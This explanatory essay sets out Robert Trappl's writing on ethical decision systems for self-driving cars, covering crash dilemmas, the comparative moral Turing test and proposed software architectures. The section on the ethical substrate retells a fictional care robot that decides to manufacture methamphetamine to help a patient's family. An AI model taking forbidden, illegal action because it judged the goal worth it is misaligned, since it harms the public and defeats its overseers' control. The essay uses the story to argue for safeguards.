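# Robert Trappl on ethical decision systems for self-driving cars

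## Trappl's two texts and what he means by an ethical system

Robert Trappl is an Austrian researcher in artificial intelligence and in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Born in Vienna in 1939, he took degrees in electrical engineering, sociology and psychology, and he heads the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1984. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' profile *Robert Trappl*, the institute is not-for-profit and has more than 20 scientists, and Trappl is professor emeritus of medical cybernetics and artificial intelligence. In 2015 and 2016 he published two short texts on the kind of moral decision system that a self-driving car needs. This is a problem in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into machines.

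A self-driving car's software selects manoeuvres by procedures that engineers wrote beforehand, and sometimes every available manoeuvre may harm someone. The choice of manoeuvre then determines who is put at risk. Trappl (2015) begins *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* with a school bus driver who, in the winter of 2013, saw a deer on the road and turned sharply to miss it. The bus skidded off the snow, rolled down a steep meadow and came to rest against some tree trunks. Many of the children were severely injured, but none died. Trappl calls this an ethical decision, "though a wrong one", and adds that people mostly do not notice the role of ethics in their decisions.

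Unlike the bus driver, whoever programs a self-driving bus must either write down how much a deer counts against a busload of children or accept whatever ranking the steering software happens to produce.

### A manual and a piano

The chapter with the bus is the first of ten. Trappl's institute chose potential contributors mostly based on their published work, asked them for position papers and then invited them to a two-day workshop in Vienna. Most of the chapters grew out of that workshop. The Austrian Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology paid for it, including travel and hotel rooms, but little of the book is about transport. Trappl's chapter is the only one with cars in its title, and he doesn't discuss them in any depth until its last page of text.

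Trappl acknowledges that good overviews of robot ethics already existed. He wanted a more practical book that would help the designer of a particular robot select ethical rules and build them in. The part on requirements covers what people need from a robot that lives or works among them. In it, Brigitte Krenn writes about robots as tools and as ethical agents, Sabine Payr about the ethics of human–robot interaction, and Jaap Ham and Andreas Spahn about robots that persuade. The part on methods presents formal techniques for moral reasoning in software, and the part on implementations covers attempts to apply such techniques.

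Trappl uses the phrase "ethical system" for two different things. Sometimes he means a set of moral principles that a designer could adopt, and he lists Asimov's laws (the ranked rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction), utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest total good for everyone affected) and principlism (the four principles of medical ethics). Elsewhere he means a part of the robot itself, as when he asks where in the software to put the ethical system. A designer needs both, because choosing a theory such as utilitarianism doesn't settle what to build, and a well-engineered component can still carry out a bad theory.

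His preface includes a story about a component of this sort, "Das Justizklavier" (The Justice Piano), which the Austrian writer Alexander Roda Roda wrote in 1906. In it, an inventor offers a ruler somewhere in the Maghreb a small piano that would do away with judges, lawyers and slow trials. The black keys stand for offences, such as burglary and adultery, and the white keys stand for extenuating circumstances, such as being a minor or being drunk. When someone presses the right keys, the piano prints the verdict. The ruler is delighted and, after some thought, asks whether the inventor could attach two pedals, marked "Opposition" and "Government".

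Trappl concludes from this that matters have since become far more complex, and that "a simple rule-based expert system would not suffice" for a robot's ethical decisions. (An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules its makers have taken from human specialists.) He does not explain why, but the piano suggests one reason. Its verdict depends only on the keys, so a circumstance without a key cannot count, and a car on a snowy road will meet many such circumstances. The pedals create a separate problem that more keys would not solve, because they let whoever controls the machine tilt its verdicts. Trappl draws no moral from the pedals, though they are the point of Roda Roda's joke.

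The word "simple" matters in his sentence because several contributors to the manual work with logic and rules. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, for example, uses a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Trappl therefore uses the piano to warn against fixed tables of offences and excuses, not to reject rules in general.

### Explicit systems and implicit ethics

Trappl writes that every robot must follow ethical principles, especially in complex social environments. A robot has implicit ethics if its moral behaviour results from its ordinary decision processes. It has an explicit ethical system if its designers gave it a separate part for making moral judgements and its actions follow from that part. The manual deals with explicit systems.

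A car may slow down beside a parked lorry because its planning software assigns a penalty to every collision and the lorry hides a stretch of pavement. This is implicit ethics, because the car's behaviour helps protect a hidden pedestrian though no part of the software treats this as a moral matter. In a car with an explicit system, some component would compare the available manoeuvres in moral terms, for example by the harm each might do to each person nearby, and the car would act on the result. The border is less sharp in practice than in the definition. An engineer who sets a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a lamp post has made a moral judgement and put it into a planner that has no ethical component.

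The philosopher James Moor made a similar distinction. Czyszczoń (2025) lists the four levels of Moor's scheme as machines with an ethical impact, implicit moral agents, explicit moral agents and full moral agents, and examines whether the scheme is still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. Trappl's chapter does not refer to Moor, and his two terms are narrower, since they concern where a robot's good behaviour comes from, not whether the robot is an agent in any richer sense.

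A car may not need an explicit ethical system. Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles starts with the aim of making the roads safer for everyone, and holds that nobody should license automated driving unless it promises less harm than human drivers cause. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* points out that this amounts to treating cars as implicit ethical agents. Better sensors and earlier braking would meet the demand with no moral component on board. In the second chapter of Trappl's manual, Krenn, his colleague at the Vienna institute, similarly argues that if robots are multi-purpose tools, designers should conceive of them as implicit ethical agents and start by constraining their actions so that unethical outcomes do not occur.

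Trappl gives two reasons why robots need ethical systems: they should act cooperatively, and they should understand human decisions. He gives both in a passage about robots as workmates and as companions for old people, and neither has much to do with crashes, although a car would be safer if it could predict that a human driver will swerve for a deer. He writes only briefly about cars, saying that there will be many decisions like the bus driver's and that they "will require ethical systems". He does not argue that implicit ethics would fail there. Winfield and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, begin from much the same premise, that driverless cars will have to make choices with ethical consequences. But one can accept this premise and still doubt that a car needs a separate component for those choices.

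The need for an ethical system depends largely on how often careful driving leaves a car with only harmful options. If this almost never happens, ordinary caution is enough in nearly all cases, and Krenn's first step provides most of what is needed. In the rare cases where caution isn't enough, though, a planner with no ethical component still produces a manoeuvre, and somebody gets hit as a result of penalties that engineers may have tuned for other purposes. An explicit ethical system would at least give an investigator something to read afterwards. This seems the better argument for having one, though Trappl doesn't make it.

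### Whose principles, and whose body

Trappl stresses that the ethical principles for a robot need not be the same as those for the people who design, develop and deploy it. He gives no example of the difference, but Krenn's chapter discusses five principles of robotics that a British research council published in 2011. They require, among other things, that humans and not robots be the responsible agents, that a robot's machine nature be transparent, and that some person be legally responsible for it. These are duties for manufacturers, owners and lawmakers, and a car could not fulfil them through its driving.

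Krenn also describes MEESTAR, a German procedure from 2013 for assessing assistive technology. Assessors consider a specific device for a specific person under seven headings, including privacy and self-determination, and grade it on a scale from ethically uncritical to unacceptable. She notes that a computer cannot run these assessments directly because they are complex qualitative judgements, but she thinks they may help designers work out what an ethically aware machine should be able to do.

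A manufacturer might test its car honestly, publish the car's limits and accept liability, but its engineers would still need a rule for when the car cannot avoid hitting one person or another. A car could also have an admirable rule for that situation, and so a good ethical system in Trappl's sense, even if its manufacturer wronged the public by selling it with poor sensors.

Trappl also distinguishes companion robots from self-driving cars. A companion for an older person deals with that person "on a body-to-body basis", whereas in a self-driving car "the human is inside the body of the robot!" He returns to this difference when he discusses crashes. If a care robot throws itself down the stairs to break someone's fall, only a machine is lost. If a car drives off a cliff to spare an oncoming vehicle, it takes its passenger along, so a rule of self-sacrifice that looks noble in a care robot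 would make the car sacrifice its customer. The people the car might hit are outside it and may never have agreed to anything. A designer therefore cannot simply reuse a care robot's ethical system in a car.

### The comparative moral Turing test

To test whether such a system works, Trappl proposes what he calls the comparative moral Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person. An evaluator looks at the decisions a human and a robot made in the same situations calling for ethical judgement. The robot passes if the evaluator correctly identifies which of them made the decision in no more than 50% of the cases.

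Trappl credits the test to Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who published it in 2000 in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. They named the test, but Trappl describes a procedure that they considered and then improved on. They saw that an evaluator might identify the machine because it consistently behaved better than a person would, and that it would be absurd to fail it for that. In their comparative version, the evaluator judges which of the two agents acted less morally instead of trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if it is not judged less moral significantly more often than the human.

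The snowy road example shows the difference. If a robot bus brakes in a straight line and hits the deer, an evaluator who knows that human drivers tend to swerve for animals will guess which driver was the robot. If this happens often enough, the robot fails Trappl's version of the test. It does well in Allen, Varner and Zinser's version, because the driver who swerved put a busload of children at risk. A robot bus that copied the swerve would be hard to tell from the human and would pass Trappl's version, even though Trappl calls that decision wrong.

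A smaller flaw is that Trappl's threshold leaves no margin for luck. Someone who guesses blindly between two agents will be right about half the time, and over 100 cases has roughly a 46% chance of getting more than 50 right. A robot whose decisions were indistinguishable from a human's would therefore fail the test almost half the time. Requiring the evaluator to beat chance by a statistically significant amount would fix this.

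Even in its proper form, the test sets a modest standard, since a machine can pass by doing no worse than the human it is compared with. The German code sets a higher standard by allowing a licence only if the machine reduces harm.

### The 2016 introduction

Trappl ends his chapter by remarking that ethical systems in self-driving cars raise so many questions that the topic "may form the content of another book". By the time the manual came out, his institute was already holding lectures on the topic, including one by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on 21 October 2015. In *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Coeckelbergh (2015) asked what happens to attention and responsibility when a human and a machine take turns driving. He also raised a "problem of other cars": people on the road may not know whether an approaching car has a human driver, and if they know it has none, they may be unable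 to read its intentions.

On 26 November, the day the electronic edition of the manual appeared, Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who had co-written one of the manual's chapters, spoke to the institute. In *On Creative Self-Driving Cars*, Bringsjord (2015) rejected the argument that driverless cars can do without creativity because driving is not creative work. He drew on real examples of inventive human drivers and sketched first steps toward engineering a creative car.

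Both men then wrote for the 2016 issue of *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, where Trappl has been editor-in-chief. His second text, *Ethical Systems for Self-Driving Cars* (Trappl, 2016), opens that group of papers and runs three pages, 745 to 747. Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, report its argument in a single sentence, saying that Trappl stresses the need to consider important conceptual differences between the contexts in which humans and machines make moral decisions.

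They also describe the papers published with it. Coeckelbergh writes about how users experience the technology and how it changes relations between people. Bringsjord and Atriya Sen warn against confusing a car's intelligence with its ethical capacities, and want policymakers to make better-informed choices. Jason Millar calls for an investigation of ethical decision-making in the cars, and Noah Goodall shifts the emphasis from ethics to risk.

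Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy's sentence on Trappl needs some caution because it sounds much like their own thesis, that public debate frames machine decisions badly and neglects how they differ from human ones. Trappl may well have written what they report, but they do not list the differences he had in mind or say what he thought should follow from them.

One plausible candidate comes from the same issue. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observes that a human driver acts on instinct, while an automated car follows logic that programmers may have written years before the crash. If Trappl meant this sort of difference, it is a problem for the test in his earlier chapter, which requires a human and a robot to decide in the same situation. The bus driver had a moment to react to one deer on one road, while the programmers of a robot bus would have months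 to decide how every such bus should respond to any deer. People readily forgive a driver's bad reflex, but they would have less reason to forgive programmers who had time to think before choosing the same swerve.

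## How three ethical theories decide Trappl's crash cases

Programmers who have months to decide how a bus should respond to a deer need a principle to decide by. Trappl describes three ethical theories that he considers usable for robots, partly following an earlier survey by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. He claims that all three lead to the same answer in a well-known crash case, a choice between two motorcyclists, but only one does so without further assumptions. If all three did agree, a designer could put off choosing among them, at least for that case.

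### Laws, sums and principles

Isaac Asimov's laws come from his short story "Runaround", later collected in *I, Robot* (1950). Under Law One, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under Law Two, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with Law One. Under Law Three, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with Law One or Law Two. Asimov later added Law Zero, which takes priority over the others and extends Law One from a single human being to humanity.

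Goodall (2014) says in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device to show how such a system fails. Goodall applies Law One literally to a car and gets absurd results. The car could not brake suddenly to avoid a collision, because braking might give its passengers whiplash. It might not even leave the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk of hurting someone.

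Utilitarianism goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In Trappl's version, the robot takes each available action in turn, multiplies its utility for each person by the probability that the person will experience it, and adds up the products. It then chooses the action with the largest sum. For an action *a* that affects *n* people, the sum is

total(*a*) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where u₁ is what the action is worth to the first person and p₁ is the probability that this person experiences it. Harms count as negative utilities, so in a crash case the car would usually be looking for the total closest to zero.

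Trappl has doubts about both factors. "Good" is hard to define, so most applications use "utility" instead, and decision theorists simplify their experiments by measuring utility in dollars or euros, which works at least over a limited range. The probabilities are no easier to estimate, and he points to how disappointed people can look when someone who thought they knew them well gives them the wrong present. Even so, he thinks we can "risk" choosing by the sum.

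Measuring harm in money causes problems on the road that it doesn't cause in a laboratory. Goodall points out that a car minimising damage in dollars would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Such a car would also need a dollar value for deaths. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) reports that the United States Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one fatality. Economists infer such figures partly from the extra pay people demand for hazardous jobs. The amount people accept for a slightly higher risk of death may not measure what they lose when death is nearly certain, as it can be in a crash case.

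Principlism comes from medicine and has four principles. Autonomy requires a doctor to respect the patient's decisions, for example by explaining the risks of an operation and getting signed consent. Beneficence requires the treatment to benefit the patient, and nonmaleficence requires it to do no harm. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens across society, and Trappl calls this principle surprising at first glance but equally important. He suspects that medicine can state its ethics more easily than other professions, such as law, where it is less clear whether a lawyer should try to win every case, even for a guilty client, earn as much as possible, or accept only poor clients.

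Trappl calls principlism the obvious system for assistive robots, but he names no equivalent for cars. One likely reason is that a care robot, like a doctor, usually cares for one person, and three of the four principles concern how to treat that person. A crash case involves several people, and the car can protect one only by endangering another. Justice is the only principle about dividing harm among people, and Trappl's wording of it does not specify which division is fair.

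### The deer and the cliff

The school bus is the easiest of Trappl's cases. He says the driver was wrong to swerve to avoid a deer, and all three theories lead to the same verdict. Asimov's laws protect humans first and the robot itself last, but they don't protect deer. Trappl's utilitarian sum covers "all persons involved", which excludes the deer. Bentham would have counted its suffering, but would hardly have ranked it above that of a busload of children. Nonmaleficence protects the children on board. So the bus should brake and stay on the road. This verdict depends on a forecast of what swerving would do, because on a dry road with nobody else about, swerving around a large animal might be safer for everyone than hitting it.

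In the cliff case, Trappl asks his readers to imagine sitting in an SUV on a narrow road while a Mini approaches at high speed, and whether they would prefer to go over the cliff to avoid crushing the Mini. He brings up Law Two but doesn't answer the question. Law One forbids the car both to take its passenger over the cliff and to crush the people in the Mini. If the passenger orders the car to stay on the road, that order conflicts with Law One, so Law Two does not require the car to obey. A designer could instead decide that Law One rules out both options equally and let the car follow the order, but then the passenger decides who dies, and few passengers would choose to go over the cliff.

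The utilitarian answer depends on how many people are in each car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fall would certainly kill the SUV's only occupant, while a collision would kill that occupant with a probability of 10% and each person in the Mini with a probability of 40%. With two people in the Mini, a collision means 0.9 expected deaths, fewer than the one death from the fall, so the SUV should stay on the road. With three people, a collision means 1.3 expected deaths, so the SUV should drive over the edge, and its owner would have to accept being killed because the Mini held a third person.

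Principlism makes the cliff hard to justify. The passenger hasn't consented to die, and doctors may not kill one patient to save three others.

Trappl's case may also leave out an option. In a similar example from Goodall, a bus veers into a car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past it. Squeezing past avoids a crash only if the bus returns to its own lane, which is unlikely. Otherwise, it causes a worse collision than hitting the bus head-on. A real SUV on a cliff road would probably have a similarly risky option.

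### Two motorcyclists

In the motorcyclist case, a car about to crash can swerve into either of two riders, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Trappl took it from a 2014 *Wired* article by the philosopher Patrick Lin and credits the case itself to Goodall. He writes that a car following Asimov's laws, utilitarianism or principlism would hit the rider with the helmet, because the risk of harming that rider is lower.

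Goodall used the case only against consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judges actions by their results. He argued that many people would think it unfair for a car to target those who had paid for safety rather than those who had not. Trappl is right about utilitarianism, at least for a single crash, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive.

Asimov's laws don't produce this result. Law One forbids injuring either rider and does not rank them. A designer could read it as an instruction to make harm as unlikely as possible, but a rider hit by a car will almost certainly be harmed, even with a helmet. To choose to hit the helmeted rider, the car must also weigh how bad the harm would be, which adds a utilitarian calculation to Law One. Law Zero doesn't favor either choice, since humanity survives both. If the designer treats Law One as tied and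 nobody gives an order, the car follows Law Three and hits whichever rider would damage it less.

Principlism could support either choice. Nonmaleficence, read as "do the least harm", supports Trappl's answer. Justice counts against it, because the careful rider would bear a burden that exists only because the other rider was careless. Autonomy may also count against it, because an adult who knowingly rides without a helmet has accepted a greater chance of dying in a crash, though hardly agreed to be hit. Trappl lists the four principles without weights, so his answer follows only if the designer gives justice less weight than the difference in the riders' chances of survival.

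The robotics website Robohub put this case to its readers in *Autonomous car poll* (2014), and few agreed with the answer Trappl expects from all three theories. In the poll, 2% wanted the car to hit the helmeted rider, 10% wanted it to hit the other rider, 45% wanted it to brake and leave the rest to chance, and 30% thought it should not be able to detect helmets at all. But when asked about unavoidable crashes in general, 52% favoured minimising overall harm. A poll of a website's readers is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that people can approve of the utilitarian rule and still reject it when they see whom the car would hit.

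### When riders know the rule

Trappl also asks, if the rule became common knowledge, "would that not invite motorcyclists not to wear helmets?" A motorcyclist writing for Zócalo Public Square admits to being a possible example of this. The same article cites a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, which found that helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%.

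How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has, so the ones below are invented, although the helmet's effect falls within the regulator's range. Suppose that 50% of bareheaded riders die when a car hits them, compared with 35% of helmeted riders. Hitting the helmeted rider then means 0.35 expected deaths, and hitting the bareheaded rider means 0.50. A car that ignored helmets would hit each rider half the time, for an average of 0.425. The rule saves 0.075 lives per crash case compared with that car.

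Suppose a hypothetical country has a million motorcyclists, half of whom wear helmets. A hundred times a year, a self-driving car must hit either a helmeted rider or a bareheaded one, so the rule saves 7.5 lives a year. But every rider also has a 1% chance each year of an ordinary serious crash, involving no such choice, with the same death rates. A rider who gives up their helmet because of the rule therefore adds 0.0015 expected deaths a year (1% of 0.15).

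| Riders who give up helmets | Lives saved in crash cases | Lives lost in ordinary crashes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 saved |
| 2,500 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 saved |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| 20,000 | 7.5 | 30 | 22.5 lost |

The rule starts to cause more deaths than it prevents once about 5,000 riders, one in a hundred of those who wore helmets, have stopped wearing them. This estimate ignores a slight change in the mix of riders the cars encounter. Helmet quality doesn't affect the break-even number, because a better helmet increases the deaths prevented and the deaths caused in the same proportion. If there are C crash cases a year and each rider has a yearly chance r of an ordinary serious crash, the break-even number is C/(2r) riders, so it is lower when crash cases are rarer.

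But rarity also weakens the incentive. In this imaginary country, a helmeted rider's yearly chance of dying because a car followed the rule is 0.007%. Riding without a helmet would add 0.15 percentage points to the chance of dying in an ordinary crash, about twenty times as much. A rider who compared the two risks would keep the helmet on. Trappl's worry therefore holds only if some riders misjudge the danger, or dislike helmets and want an excuse not to wear one. Only one rider in a hundred has to be like that, so the worry is still reasonable.

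The calculation also shows that utilitarianism can give different answers for a single manoeuvre and for a general rule. A utilitarian choosing one manoeuvre would hit the rider with the helmet. But programmers choose software for every car on the road, so a utilitarian programmer must also count the riders who would stop wearing helmets, and may reject the rule. Even if the rule saved lives overall, Goodall's objection that it is unfair would remain.

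### Big cars and small ones

Trappl raises the same issue about a car that must hit either a Mini or an SUV. He asks whether sales of big cars will fall if self-driving cars are known to hit the bigger vehicle, and whether a car with such a system would sell well. A utilitarian would generally choose to hit the SUV, because its occupants have more protection. Here, though, the incentive to avoid buying a big car may be a good one, because an SUV's weight protects its occupants partly by putting the people it hits in more danger, whereas a helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else. If the rule put some buyers off big cars, it might save lives in ordinary crashes too.

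Robohub's readers also found this choice easier to accept. A fifth of them would have the car hit the SUV and 3% the compact car. The share choosing the SUV was ten times the share who would hit the helmeted rider. Robohub's explanation is that driving either sort of car is legal and normal, while a rider with a helmet has the moral high ground over one without.

Trappl also wonders whether a fair choice should depend on the size of the self-driving car itself, so that it looks for "an equal match". Goodall considered a similar idea based on crash compatibility, the engineering term for how much damage one type of vehicle does to another. A car could aim for the more compatible vehicle. Goodall thought this might improve safety but rejected it as morally unacceptable because it again targets the safer vehicles. Trappl doesn't choose between these options and adds another, an ethics setting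 on the dashboard.

### Whether such cases are worth a designer's time

Crash cases resemble the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five workmen or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Many writers on self-driving cars think such cases are a poor guide to design.

One objection to crash cases like these is that they hardly ever happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car will rarely be travelling fast enough to face such a dilemma and still have enough control to make a meaningful choice. Another objection is that the cases leave out too much. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, gives three reasons for scepticism that he developed with Jilles Smids: in trolley cases, only a handful of moral considerations matter, responsibility for the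 danger is set aside, and the outcomes are certain. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a car makes a long sequence of decisions from incomplete information. Engineers might have to train a learning system on thousands of examples to teach it what to do in a trolley case, and they would first have to tell it which answer was right.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the cases even if no car will ever face one. He compares them to the ideal gas law. No ideal gas exists, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate a feature that makes an action right or wrong. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car can either brake, leaving the crowd to die, or drive into the motorcyclist and deflect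 the skid. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing and allowing harm also matters.

His answer to the point about uncertainty applies directly to Trappl's formula. Probabilities measure how likely each outcome is, but someone must still decide how good or bad each outcome would be before it makes sense to calculate expected utility. Trolley cases help with that decision. Roff's remark about training supports him, since engineers who must specify the right answer need some way of finding it.

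The comparison with gases has a weakness, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, but nobody can measure this for a moral judgement. Keeling expects his critics to show that a feature which matters in the simple case stops mattering in the messy one. That seems reasonable for the helmet case, because penalising the careful rider is no less unfair when the outcome of a crash is uncertain.

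Keeling accepts, however, that there is a decisive objection to programming a car with instructions for trolley cases, because they depend on the car knowing how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. The instructions are also explicit rules, while engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn from examples. So a designer can learn from the helmet case that harm is not the only thing that counts, but "hit the helmeted rider" would be a bad rule to program into a car.

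In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) call trolley problems extreme and rarely applicable, and focus on everyday dilemmas in which a human driver might sensibly bend a traffic rule. Their system checks whether a car's behaviour fits the reasons that drivers, policymakers and vulnerable road users would be expected to have, and has the car replan its path if it does not. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) similarly argues that attention to rare cases can obscure decisions about following distances and giving way to pedestrians, which together account for most of public safety.

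*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), by contrast, treats the trolley problem as something engineers now have to solve. It proposes a component that learns from human feedback. One version minimises casualties, and another, based on Immanuel Kant's ethics, never uses a person merely as a means. Learning from feedback removes the need for hand-written rules, but the car would still need to identify who is in danger. The feedback may also be inconsistent if people approve of minimising harm but refuse to hit the rider with the helmet. The paper describes every junction where a collision is imminent as a form of trolley problem. This is an exaggeration, because braking will often be best for everyone.

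A car could face the helmet case on any ordinary trip, without a crash and with plenty of time to choose. Goodall observes that a car that valued every life equally would leave more room when passing a motorcyclist without a helmet than one in full protective gear, because the rider without a helmet is less likely to survive a collision.

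## Where the ethical system sits in the car's software

Trappl asks where in a robot's software to put the ethical system, the part that would, for example, make a car give more room to a motorcyclist without a helmet. The lower level of the software reads the sensors and controls the motors, or in a car the brakes and steering. The higher level recognises objects, predicts what they will do and plans. Trappl writes that "one could" argue that the only appropriate place is between these two levels. He doesn't commit himself to this view, and refers the reader to the chapter of his manual that defends it.

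### A layer that nothing can bypass

That chapter, by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, begins with a story set in 2084. A hospital company buys an empathy module for the robots that nurse its dying patients. One robot is caring for a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will end up on the streets. The robot finds an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes methamphetamine to provide for his family, and decides to do the same. The company had dropped its expensive ethical controls, and the makers of the module had no reason to add any. In a second story, terrorists steal a military robot and delete its ethics software, which ran on top of the operating system like any other program.

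The proposed remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that must approve any action the higher modules request. It uses deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, forbidden or optional. Each module supplies a list for each of these categories, together with its knowledge. A module's inner workings don't matter, so even one that throws darts at a wall would be acceptable. The robot adds its own lists and its knowledge of the world. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical premises, then searches all of this for a contradiction, such as an obligatory action that leads to a forbidden one. If there is no contradiction, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the substrate can reject a newly installed module or look for the smallest change that would make the premises consistent again.

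Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran a version of the nursing story through a theorem prover. One module contained the information that the patient needed money and that the robot had no legal way of getting any. The empathy module required the robot to take care of the patient's needs. Each module passed when checked separately, but the prover found a contradiction when they were combined, because they required the robot to sell drugs and its own rules forbade that.

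A car could have the same problem. Suppose one module must get the passenger to the airport by nine, and another calculates that the only way to do this is to speed past a school. Neither module has made an error, and a substrate with a rule against speeding would detect the conflict before the car set off.

It would be less useful in a crash. If the rules forbid the car to hit either of two people and it cannot avoid hitting one, the premises contradict each other whatever the car does, and proving this does not give the car a manoeuvre to carry out. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia writes in the manual's next chapter that classical deontic logics fail whenever moral norms conflict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a simple logic mainly to explain their idea. The system they were building tries a quick check first, then an analogy with past decisions, and then two more powerful but slower logics. It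 therefore reasons most slowly about the hardest problems, which is a drawback in a crash, when there is the least time.

Their system also did not meet their own requirement, because they had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. They compare an add-on ethics program to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet. A car manufacturer that writes its own software could build the layer in more easily.

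### A principle learned from cases

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's chapter is about how a robot should rank its possible actions. They start with cases on which ethicists agree, and score each action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Suppose a patient refuses his medication, and a care robot can either tell a nurse or keep quiet. Telling the nurse scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting his autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the scores for keeping quiet from those for telling the nurse gives (2, −2). If the ethicists agree that the robot should tell the nurse, (2, −2) becomes an example of a right answer.

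A learning program, GenEth, then looks for a general principle that fits all the examples. Under the principle it found for the medication case, the robot notifies someone if doing so is at least one degree better at preventing harm, or at least three degrees better at bringing benefit. A third clause sets minimum scores for harm, benefit and autonomy together.

When the robot is running, it uses the principle to sort its available actions by their current scores, then carries out one of those ranked highest. It sorts them again as circumstances change. Afterwards, it can report which clause decided the choice and which cases that clause came from, a record that a crash investigator would want. The Andersons tried this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

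Ordinary driving would supply plenty of cases that ethicists agree on, such as staying behind a cyclist when there is no room to pass, but crash cases would not. The Andersons think it unwise to let machines operate in a domain where ethicists can't reach a consensus. If "domain" means driving as a whole, disagreement over two motorcyclists could keep self-driving cars off the road even if they hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. It would be more sensible to apply the rule narrowly and not let the car use information whose moral weight is disputed, such as who is wearing a helmet. The method also has no obvious place for probability. It would have to represent both a tiny chance of killing someone and a near-certain bruise as a few degrees of harm.

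The manual covers three other approaches. In the belief-desire-intention model, an agent forms its intentions from its beliefs and desires. Mihnea Tufiş and Ganascia add norms and a way to resolve conflicts between them. Stan Franklin and colleagues' model of the mind, LIDA, repeats a cycle of perceiving, attending and acting, in which both feelings and stored rules can influence the choice. In logic programming, the designer writes knowledge as logical rules from which the program draws conclusions. Ari Saptawijaya and Luís Moniz Pereira use it to model aspects of moral judgement.

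None of the demonstrations described here involved a car. They included the nursing story and the Nao. In another, Tufiş and Ganascia had a software agent act out a science-fiction story about a robot and a neglected baby. Tamas Madl and Franklin put a care robot in a simple two-dimensional simulation.

### Risk on every trip

In the 2016 journal issue that also contains Trappl's second text, Goodall keeps trolley problems as a way to test a proposed system but wants research to move on to risk management. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Trappl's utilitarian sum uses the same arithmetic, but Goodall's car does the calculation all the time and includes small things such as delay.

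One of Goodall's examples comes from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the next lane to see better, at a small risk of hitting a vehicle that its sensors have missed. To weigh the better view against the risk, the car needs a common scale. The US Department of Transportation valued an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30 and the prevention of a death at $9.4 million. At those values, saving one passenger ten seconds is worth about four cents and justifies adding at most about a one in 250 million risk of death.

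Risk management always recommends an action, whereas a set of rules may conflict. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision with another vehicle, even if braking would make the crash much milder. With risk management, investigators could also look up the car's calculations after a crash and adjust the values.

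Goodall acknowledges the drawbacks. Since a dollar value for preventing a death suits only small risks, he suggests it should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A sum of risks also ignores who bears them. In another patent he describes, a car between a lorry and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone having consulted them.

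The same thing happens with cyclists. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that driving closer to a cyclist raises both the probability of a collision and the harm it is likely to cause. Suppose a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist ten million times, and can keep to one of three positions. The numbers below are invented. Harm is measured from 0 to 1. It is 0.2 for the car's passenger in a collision with the lorry and 0.8 for the cyclist in a collision with the car. Risk is the number of collisions times the harm. The example leaves out the lorry driver because neither collision would hurt them.

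| Car's position | Collisions with lorry | Collisions with cyclist | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to cyclist | 20 | 40 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| In the middle | 40 | 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Close to lorry | 80 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

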